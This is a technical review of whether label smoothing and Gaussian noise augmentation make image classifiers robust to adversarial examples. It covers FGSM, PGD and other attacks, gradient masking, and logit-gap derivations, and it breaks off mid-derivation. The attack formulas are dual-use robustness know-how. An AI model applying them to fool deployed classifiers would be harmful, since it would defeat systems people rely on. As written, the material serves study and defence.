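# Label smoothing and noise augmentation in classifier training: adversarial robustness and the cost to clean accuracy

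## Adversarial examples, the attacks used to test for them, and the two training changes

Label smoothing and noise augmentation are two small changes to how engineers train neural networks to classify images. Label smoothing shifts a little of the training label's weight from the correct class to every other class. In noise augmentation, the network trains on copies of the images with random noise added to the pixels. Both add almost no computation, and engineers mostly use them as regularizers, to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Several research groups have also reported that they protect a classifier against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network gets wrong. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, asked whether such regularizers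 could replace adversarial training, the standard defence, which takes far more computation. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested label smoothing on its own and judged the robustness it gives to be incomplete. Much of the disagreement depends on which attacks each group ran and how strong they made them.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each of $K$ classes. These scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

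$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. For three classes with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, where $y$ is the label vector. An ordinary label is "one-hot": 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The loss then depends only on the differences between the correct logit $z_y$ and its rivals:

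$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

This quantity shrinks as the gaps widen but never reaches zero, so ordinary training can always reduce it by pushing the logits further apart.

An attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, using the same backpropagation that training uses for the weights. This input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker aims to move the image across a decision boundary, the set of images at which two classes tie for the largest logit.

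Most of the experiments use three small datasets with ten classes each. MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST uses the same format for images of clothing, which are harder to tell apart. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, so each image has 3,072 values, compared with 784 in the other two datasets. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, report clean accuracy of 99.2% on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10 for ordinarily trained networks.

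### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example for an image $x$ is a second image $x'$ that the network misclassifies and that lies close to $x$. "Close" needs a measure and a limit. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, and two measures dominate the literature:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

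An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value, but the attacker can change every pixel. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a tiny change to all of them.

The usual L-infinity budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10, which many papers write as $\varepsilon = 8$. The MNIST budget can be about ten times larger because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a digit stays legible under a change that would ruin a photograph. There is still a ceiling, because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. Fashion-MNIST has no comparable standard budget, so a robustness figure on it means little unless the budget is also given. L2 budgets vary more from paper to paper. Fu and colleagues use 140/255, about 0.55,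 on CIFAR-10. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.7, so this L2 budget and the usual L-infinity budget allow quite different sets of images.

Researchers were at first puzzled that such small changes could work. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained it using only a linear model. Let a score be $w^\top x$, with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the change per pixel stays fixed. With CIFAR-10's image size and perturbation budget, the score rises by roughly 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no pixel moves by more than about 3% of its range. Modern networks are not linear, but their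 designers choose components that behave almost linearly because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes the networks vulnerable in the same way.

### The attacks

That argument leads directly to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker treats the loss as linear around the image and takes one step of the largest permitted size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

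An implementation then clips the result to the valid pixel range, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a network of maxout units to 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size $\eta$ and computes a fresh gradient at each new point:

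$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget instead of from the clean image, and may restart from several such points, keeping any attack that succeeds. Summers and Dinneen (2019) warn in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* that a network trained against attacks that always begin at the clean image can easily become robust only at the training points.

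FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker can use the network's weights and gradients. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss can do much better than PGD. They had restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the loss always reached a similar final value. They tested only networks with ordinary or adversarial training, so their evidence may not apply to a network with an unusual loss surface.

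PGD can climb something other than cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The one they favoured works on the logits directly. In its untargeted form, where any wrong class will do, the attacker lowers the margin

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

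until it turns negative, at which point the image has crossed the boundary. Because the softmax plays no part, the gradient does not fade when the network is very confident, as the gradient of cross-entropy does. Carlini and Wagner's own attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, trading distance against margin. Many later papers write "CW" for something simpler, ordinary PGD with the margin as its loss, and Fu and colleagues caution that the two are not the same attack.

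In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a source network and feeds them to a target network. The attack doesn't require access to the target's gradients, and it often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Its success depends on the source. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy under direct 7-step PGD, 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from an ordinarily trained network.

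Other attacks use only the network's outputs, without backpropagated gradients. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) evaluates the loss at two points on opposite sides of the current image along a random direction, uses the difference to estimate the slope, and averages many such estimates before each step. Square Attack repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the loss improves, without estimating a slope.

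AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no manual tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a different loss; a minimum-distance attack called FAB; and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. In a table, the label "AA" can refer to only part of this set. Fu and colleagues, for example, use it for the cross-entropy version of PGD alone.

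### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example, but an attack can also miss one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that have no adversarial example within the budget, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

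The bound can be loose. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single adversarially trained MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ in several ways. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Each network was the same throughout, so the drops came from the stronger attacks. These are well-behaved cases, in which each stronger attack lowers accuracy by a few points and the figure seems to be levelling out.

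Gradient masking produces much larger errors. Gradients are masked when an attack that follows them misses adversarial examples that exist within the budget. The loss may be so flat around the image that the gradient rounds to zero, or so bumpy that the attack gets stuck. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one major conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven depended on masked gradients. They adapted attacks to each of these seven and broke six completely and one in part. They also noted that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. Their paper lists symptoms of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, consider these symptoms useful but inconclusive.

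Apparent robustness is robust accuracy that disappears under a stronger or better adapted attack. Genuine robustness persists under strong, varied and adapted attacks, or comes with a proof. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction between a network's adversarial accuracy and its adversarial *test* accuracy, since masking raises only the adversarial test accuracy. Without a proof, robustness can only be called genuine provisionally, because someone may later find a better attack.

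Defensive distillation is the standard example of apparent robustness, and the history of label smoothing as a defence begins with it. The method has four steps.

1. Train a first network, the teacher, with all logits divided by a constant $T$ (the "temperature") before the softmax.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its output probabilities. These are soft labels: a handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
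3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The reported success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later traced this to the size of the logits. Because the logits were divided by 100 during training, the network learned to make them about 100 times larger, and the division was removed at test time. The average L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) rose from 5.8 to 482. The softmax then gave the winning class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy was exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so attacks that needed that gradient made no progress. Dividing the logits by $T$ again made at least one older attack effective. FGSM remained ineffective even after this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

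Their own attacks, which use the logits, found adversarial examples for every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L-infinity change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class from 0.013 to 0.023. Both values are below the usual budget of 0.031, so the increase would not have protected a typical image.

### Label smoothing and noise augmentation

Label smoothing also trains a network on soft labels, but it needs no teacher. A formula supplies them. For smoothing strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the new label is

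$$y^{\mathrm{LS}}_k = (1 - \alpha)\, y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

so the correct class gets $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and every other class gets $\alpha/K$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets $0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91$ and each of the nine others gets 0.01, which adds up to 1. At $\alpha = 1$ all classes get 0.1 and the label carries no information. Since the target is no longer a probability of 1, the loss stops rewarding ever wider logit gaps.

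Some papers define the smoothing parameter differently. Summers and Dinneen give the correct class $1 - s$ and each other class $s/(K-1)$. The two conventions produce identical labels when $s = \alpha(1 - 1/K)$, or $s = 0.9\alpha$ for ten classes.

| $\alpha$ | Correct class | Each other class | Equivalent $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
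| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.095 | 0.855 |

Confusing the two conventions is harmless at mild strengths but not at the strengths that matter for robustness. A setting of 0.9 gives the correct class a clear lead under the first convention and no lead under the second. Fu and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.9$ for most of their tests, and Shafahi and colleagues go up to 0.95, both far above the 0.1 in the worked example.

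Noise augmentation leaves the label alone and changes the image. Each time a training image comes up, the network sees

$$\tilde{x} = x + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

with a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, independent for every pixel. Here too the units need watching. Shafahi and colleagues state $\sigma$ on the 0–1 scale for MNIST, where they often use 0.5, and on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, where they use 20 or 30. The latter correspond to about 0.08 and 0.12. The noise is therefore much weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, in spite of the larger numbers, though in both cases $\sigma$ exceeds the attacker's usual L-infinity budget.

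Neither method began as a defence. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to improve the Inception image classifier's accuracy on the ImageNet dataset. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) were, according to Shafahi and colleagues, the first to observe that it also helps against adversarial examples, and they proposed it as a substitute for defensive distillation that needs less computation. Stronger attacks later defeated defensive distillation, but label smoothing cannot work in quite the same way, because it shrinks the logits while distillation inflates them.

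Training on noisy inputs is older. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, treat it as a case of vicinal risk minimization, a proposal from 2000 to train on a small cloud around each data point instead of on the point itself. For a linear model with squared error one can see exactly what the noise does. Averaging over it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w^\top(x + n))^2\big] = (y - w^\top x)^2 + \sigma^2 \|w\|_2^2$$

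which is the original loss plus a penalty on large weights, the familiar ridge penalty of statistics. Hanselle and colleagues' scheme also brings out what the two methods have in common. Each replaces the training data with a blurred version, in the labels or in the images, and then minimises the average loss over it. No attacker appears in either objective. If a network trained this way resists attack, the resistance is a by-product, and only testing can show how far it reaches.

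Adversarial training, the usual yardstick for both, does put the attacker into the objective. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

PGD-based training runs PGD against the current network on each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the adversarial examples it finds instead of the original images. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, which takes less computation. But Mądry and colleagues found that when larger perturbations are allowed, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle the narrow range of perturbations FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested, but they could not invalidate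 the claims for PGD-based training and saw no sign that it masks gradients. The drawback is that with $N$ steps of PGD, each weight update takes $N + 1$ forward and backward passes instead of one. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 80,000 updates against a 7-step attack, which Shafahi and colleagues equate to 640,000 updates of training with label smoothing.

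## What label smoothing does to logits, gradients and decision boundaries

Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and each of the others widens, whereas the label-smoothed loss is lowest at a specific gap size that depends only on the smoothing strength $\alpha$ and the number of classes $K$. A few lines of algebra prove this, and measured logits match the result closely. Robustness is harder to determine because it also depends on how fast the gaps change as the pixels change, and that rate does not appear in the loss.

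### The preferred logit gap

Write $M_i = z_y - z_i$ for the gap between the correct logit and that of rival class $i$. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the entries of the smoothed label add up to 1, the smoothed cross-entropy is

$$L^{\mathrm{LS}} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - (1-\alpha)\,z_y - \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

Collecting the terms in $z_y$ gives the form that Fu and colleagues use:

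$$L^{\mathrm{LS}} = \underbrace{\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big)}_{\text{ordinary cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \neq y} M_i$$

The ordinary part falls as the gaps widen, while the added part rises in proportion to them. To find the balance, take the derivative with respect to one gap:

$$\frac{\partial L^{\mathrm{LS}}}{\partial M_u} = \frac{\alpha}{K} - \frac{e^{-M_u}}{1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i}} = \frac{\alpha}{K} - p_u$$

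This is zero when every wrong class has probability $\alpha/K$, so the network's output then matches the smoothed label exactly. Equal probabilities mean equal gaps. Calling the common gap $m$ and solving for it gives

$$m = \ln\Big(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

The loss is convex in the logits, so this point is the minimum. The gap $m$ is also the logarithm of the ratio between the label's two values. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91$, or about 4.5. If the network widened all nine gaps from this value to 10, ordinary cross-entropy would fall from 0.09 to almost 0, but the smoothed loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.90.

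Fu and colleagues list the approximate range of logits in networks trained at different strengths. The width of each range is close to the preferred gap:

| $\alpha$ | Preferred gap $m$ | Measured logits | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.8 |
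| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The ranges are lopsided because each image has one high logit and nine low ones. If the ten logits sum to zero, a gap of 0.75 between the correct logit and the others puts the correct one at 0.67 and the others at −0.07, almost exactly where Fu and colleagues found them.

Summers and Dinneen saw the same thing on CIFAR-10. At their setting of $s = 0.75$ ($\alpha \approx 0.83$), the correct class has three times the weight of each wrong class, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. They measured a logit range of roughly 1.2, compared with 20 without smoothing. The logits also formed two distinct peaks, as expected if nearly every image has one logit near the upper value and nine near the lower.

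Smoothing therefore also pushes the logits of the wrong classes toward equality. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't constrain them this way, so a picture of a cat may score much higher for "dog" than for "truck", provided both stay far below "cat". Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) use Jensen's inequality in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* to prove that, for any fixed total probability on the wrong classes, the smoothed loss is lowest when those classes share it equally.

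### Other ways to soften a label

The decomposition does not depend on spreading the weight evenly. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, consider any soft label of the form $q = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha q'$, where $y$ is the one-hot label and $q'$ is any probability vector over the classes. Their theorem states that

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\log p_y + \alpha\,(y - q')^\top z$$

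where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The proof is short. Each $\log p_k$ equals $z_k$ minus a quantity that is the same for all classes, and that quantity cancels because $y$ and $q'$ both add up to 1. So every kind of label smoothing is ordinary cross-entropy plus a linear penalty on the logits, and the choice of $q'$ determines which gaps the penalty covers.

Goibert and Dohmatob compare standard label smoothing with three variants of their own. Their $\alpha$ is the total weight taken from the correct class, as is Summers and Dinneen's $s$.

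| Variant | Where the removed weight goes | What the penalty measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | evenly to all wrong classes | the average gap |
| Adversarial | to the class with the smallest logit | the widest gap |
| Boltzmann | to wrong classes in proportion to $e^{-z_k/T}$ | a weighted average that favours wide gaps |
| Second-best | to the wrong class with the largest logit | the narrowest gap |

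The penalties here follow the paper's theorem, because its summary table reverses some of the signs. The adversarial variant comes from a game in which an opponent picks the worst label that still gives the correct class a weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The Boltzmann variant approaches adversarial smoothing as the temperature $T$ goes to zero and standard smoothing as $T$ grows.

Adversarial and standard label smoothing have the same ideal logits. Both losses are convex and treat all wrong classes alike, so both have their minimum where the gaps are equal, and there the widest gap is also the average gap. Second-best smoothing instead penalizes the margin between the correct class and the runner-up, which an attacker tries to push below zero. Goibert and Dohmatob note that this penalty works in the opposite direction to the hinge loss, the usual loss for widening margins. Second-best smoothing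 also leaves the remaining wrong logits free to fall without limit. In Goibert and Dohmatob's tests, all the variants performed similarly.

### Why small logits are not enough

Dividing all the logits of a trained network by 16 reproduces the sixteen-fold reduction without retraining. The probabilities become less extreme, but the largest logit is still the largest, so every prediction stays the same. The decision boundaries do not move, and every adversarial example still works. If label smoothing protects a network, it must do something besides shrinking the logits.

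Shafahi and colleagues provide a simple way to see what that would have to be. Suppose the attacker adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to the image. If the logits are roughly linear near the image, the gap to rival $i$ changes from $z_y - z_i$ to about

$$z_y - z_i + \delta^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i$$

As in FGSM, the attacker does best to move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its entry in $g$. This lowers the gap by $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $g$, is the gradient gap. The image reaches the boundary when that reduction equals the logit gap, so the smallest successful perturbation is about

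$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i\|_1}$$

With several rival classes, the one with the smallest ratio determines $\varepsilon_L$. Dividing all logits by a constant divides the ratio's numerator and denominator by that constant, so $\varepsilon_L$ does not change.

Some invented numbers show what else can happen. Take a CIFAR-10 image and the usual budget of 0.031:

| Case | Logit gap | Gradient gap | $\varepsilon_L$ |
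|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12 | 600 | 0.020 |
| Both shrink tenfold | 1.2 | 60 | 0.020 |
| Gradient gap shrinks 25-fold | 1.2 | 24 | 0.050 |
| Gradient gap shrinks only fivefold | 1.2 | 120 | 0.010 |

By this estimate, the image becomes safe only if the gradient gap shrinks considerably more than the logit gap. If the gradient gap shrinks less than the logit gap, smoothing makes the network easier to attack.

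Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training has a favourable effect on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It reduces the logit gap, which surprised them, but reduces the gradient gap far more. On MNIST, label smoothing alone also shrank the gradient gap, but the logit gap shrank so much that the estimated robustness fell very slightly. The gradient gap fell far enough to help only when they also added noise to the training images.

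Goibert and Dohmatob also argue from the gradient gap, but in their version of the formula the numerator is 1 instead of the logit gap, so any reduction in the gradient gap looks like a gain in robustness. Their version therefore leaves out the shrinking of the logit gap under smoothing, which cancelled the gain on MNIST.

To test the estimate, Shafahi and colleagues compared the share of images for which $\varepsilon_L$ exceeded the budget with the robust accuracy measured under attacks on cross-entropy and on the logit margin.

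| Network | Budget | Predicted | Measured (cross-entropy) | Measured (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.7% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 55.0% | 56.2% | 55.6% |

They consider the estimate fairly accurate on CIFAR-10 and a good rough figure on MNIST. The MNIST judgement seems generous, given an error of almost 39 points on the adversarially trained network. A budget of 0.3 moves the image far from where the attacker measured the slope, so a linear estimate is less likely to hold. The good match on CIFAR-10 is also less convincing for the adversarially trained network, because its measured figures come from one-step FGSM, which relies on the same linear assumption as the estimate. Against 20-step PGD, the same network does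 nine points worse than predicted.

The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and none of the four networks in the comparison used label smoothing. It is most useful for showing why logits and gradients have to be considered together. A smoothed network could be flat at the training image and steep a short distance away, which would make $\varepsilon_L$ far too high. The smoothed loss does not rule this out, because it sets the size of the gap at the training images but does not constrain the slopes around them.

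### Does the boundary move to the middle?

Goibert and Dohmatob argue on geometric grounds that label smoothing should improve robustness. In their account, smoothing penalises both very confident correct answers and very bad mistakes, so the network has to place its decision boundary where there are few images, near the middle between two classes.

The point about mistakes does not hold in general. With two classes, the extra term in the smoothed loss is $\frac{\alpha}{2}M$, which is negative for a misclassified image. At $M = -5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing lowers the loss from 5.01 to 4.76. Under the adversarial variant, the extra term is zero here because the correct class has the smallest logit.

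The conclusion does follow in one case. Suppose the logit gap between two classes changes linearly as one image morphs into another. If an ordinary network has a gap of 15 in favour of the first class at the first image and 5 in favour of the second class at the second image, the boundary lies three quarters of the way along, nearer the second image. Smoothing makes the two gaps equal, which moves the boundary to the halfway point.

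But a simple linear classifier can do the opposite. Put one training point of class A at position 0 and two of class B at positions 1 and 9, and fit a score $wx + b$ whose sign gives the class. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the slope $w$ keeps growing, the two points nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss, and the boundary approaches 0.5, midway between them. Under smoothing, a steep line would give the point at 9 much too wide a gap, so the best line is flatter and the boundary shifts towards class B, to about 0.65 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.90 for $\alpha = 0.9$. A deep network is flexible enough to give all three points the gap that minimizes the loss, which avoids this conflict, but that gap does not determine where between the points the boundary should go.

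Fu and colleagues draw a similar one-dimensional picture, in which a smoothed network's logits peak in the same places as an ordinary network's but have a smaller range, and the boundary points lie farther apart. The smaller range alone cannot move the boundary points apart, because scaled-down curves cross at the same points. The curves must also change shape, which Fu and colleagues assume without deriving it.

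A network can be vulnerable to attack even if its boundary lies exactly halfway between training images, because an attacker does not have to move towards another training image. On MNIST, moving a pixel halfway from black to white changes it by 0.5, well above the attack budget of 0.3. Yet when Shafahi and colleagues trained MNIST networks with label smoothing and no noise, at strengths of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95, PGD with that budget reduced accuracy to 0% each time, so the boundaries must have been much closer in other directions.

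### The Gaussian toy model

Goibert and Dohmatob also study a case simple enough for exact formulas. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each of $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, independently of the others, and the classifier answers with the sign of $w^\top x$. Its accuracy under the best possible L-infinity attack of size $\varepsilon$ is

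$$\Psi\left(\frac{w^\top \mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the clean accuracy. Multiplying $w$ by a constant changes nothing, so here too a classifier gains no robustness from smaller scores. It can gain only by redistributing weight among the features. The most robust weights are

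$$w_j \propto \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j| - \varepsilon,\, 0)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

so a feature whose mean is smaller than the attacker's budget should have no weight at all.

For example, suppose two features have means 1 and 0.25 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5. The Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy, weights them equally. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formula weights the first feature four times as heavily as the second. These weights lower clean accuracy from 86.8% to 85.4% but raise accuracy under attack from 77.6% to 79.0%.

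Goibert and Dohmatob trained linear classifiers with adversarial label smoothing on 10 and 100 features. These classifiers gave larger weights to the more informative features. They had higher accuracy under attack than the Bayes classifier, especially at small $\alpha$, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

This shows that smoothing can lead a linear classifier to rely on more robust features, but not that it must, because Goibert and Dohmatob could not find a closed form for the smoothed weights and took them from experiments. They also compared the smoothed classifier with the Bayes classifier instead of one trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The bigger limitation is that a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so one signed step is the best possible attack. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point and can mislead an attacker.

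### Tight, evenly spaced clusters

Equal logit gaps also have consequences inside the network. The last layer before the logits outputs a list of numbers $h$, the image's features, and each logit is the product $h^\top w_k$ with that class's weight vector, or "template". Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, point out that

$$\|h - w_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2h^\top w_k + \|w_k\|^2$$

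Since the first term is the same for all classes and the last is usually similar, a high logit means the features lie close to that class's template. When the gaps are equal, the features of each training image therefore lie near the template of its own class and equally far from the templates of all other classes.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* shows this by projecting the features onto the plane through the templates of three classes. For airplanes, automobiles and birds in CIFAR-10, a network trained without label smoothing produced broad clusters. A network trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ produced tight clusters arranged in a regular triangle, although the two networks had almost the same accuracy. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet gave similar pictures. The clusters are tight mainly for training images. On CIFAR-100, a cluster that was very compact in training spread towards the centre on validation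 images. There is little reason to expect deliberately altered images to stay inside the tight clusters when ordinary new images already leave them.

Researchers disagree about whether label smoothing preserves the relations between classes. Müller and colleagues found that it nearly erases information about how much an image resembles other classes. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) supports this on Fashion-MNIST, where smoothing placed all the cluster centres at equal distances. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) accepts that the clusters tighten but argues that smoothing does not damage the relations between classes, noting that similar classes also move further apart and become easier to distinguish. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) suggests that the clusters tighten because smoothing ties individual neurons to individual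 labels. On MNIST, most neurons in the layer before the logits responded mainly to a single digit.

Guo and colleagues connect the clusters to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many networks. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class centres spread out until they are all equally far apart. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with $\alpha = 0.05$ collapsed faster and further than networks trained without label smoothing. The effect was weaker when $\alpha$ was very small or very large. The feature and weight vectors kept getting shorter as $\alpha$ rose, which is why the logits are smaller.

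The distances between these well-separated clusters are measured between features, whereas the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels. Wide spacing therefore offers little protection if a tiny change in the pixels moves the features a long way, so the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap matters here too. Neither Müller and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested their networks against attacks.

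Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, analyzes label smoothing as a way to obtain an information bottleneck, which is a representation that keeps as much information about the label as possible for a given amount of information about the image. If no training image has conflicting labels and the network is flexible enough to output any probabilities for each image, label smoothing achieves the best possible trade-off on the training data, and moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 covers the whole range from full information to none.

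The representation in this proof is a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities, so the result is closely related to the preferred gap. With ten equally common classes, a label carries 3.32 bits of information. At the ideal output, the random draw conveys 2.60 bits about the label for $\alpha = 0.1$ and only 0.05 for $\alpha = 0.9$. The correct class has the largest logit in both cases, so the network's prediction is the same. Most of this compression is a loss of confidence, which scaling down the logits could also produce.

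Kudo also finds some compression of the features. In one experiment, Kudo trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs partly covered by irrelevant MNIST digits. A second classifier, trained to identify the digit from the first network's features, did markedly worse when the first network had been trained with label smoothing. Kudo acknowledges that the proof does not explain this result, because a network could compress its output and still keep redundant information in its inner layers. Kudo also leaves open why other information-bottleneck methods have reportedly improved robustness to adversarial attacks while label smoothing has given different results.

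## What training on noisy images does to gradients and decision boundaries

Label smoothing sets a target for the gaps between logits at each training image but does not constrain how quickly the logits change around it. Noise augmentation also affects this rate of change, because a network classifies noisy copies of an image more reliably if its logits vary little between them. For weak noise, a short calculation shows that this effect amounts to a penalty on input gradients. The penalty averages over all directions in which an image can change, but an attacker needs only one direction in which the logits change quickly.

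### The gradient penalty

Let $H$ be the Hessian of the loss at an image $x$, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. To second order, the loss on a noisy copy is

$$L(x+n) \approx L(x) + n^\top \nabla_x L + \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^\top H n$$

Now average over the noise. The linear term disappears because the noise has mean zero. In the quadratic term, the noise on two different pixels is uncorrelated and each pixel's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, so only the diagonal entries of $H$ survive:

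$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+n)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace adds up how sharply the loss curves along each pixel. It can be negative, so it is not yet a penalty on gradients. Splitting it with the chain rule shows what is missing:

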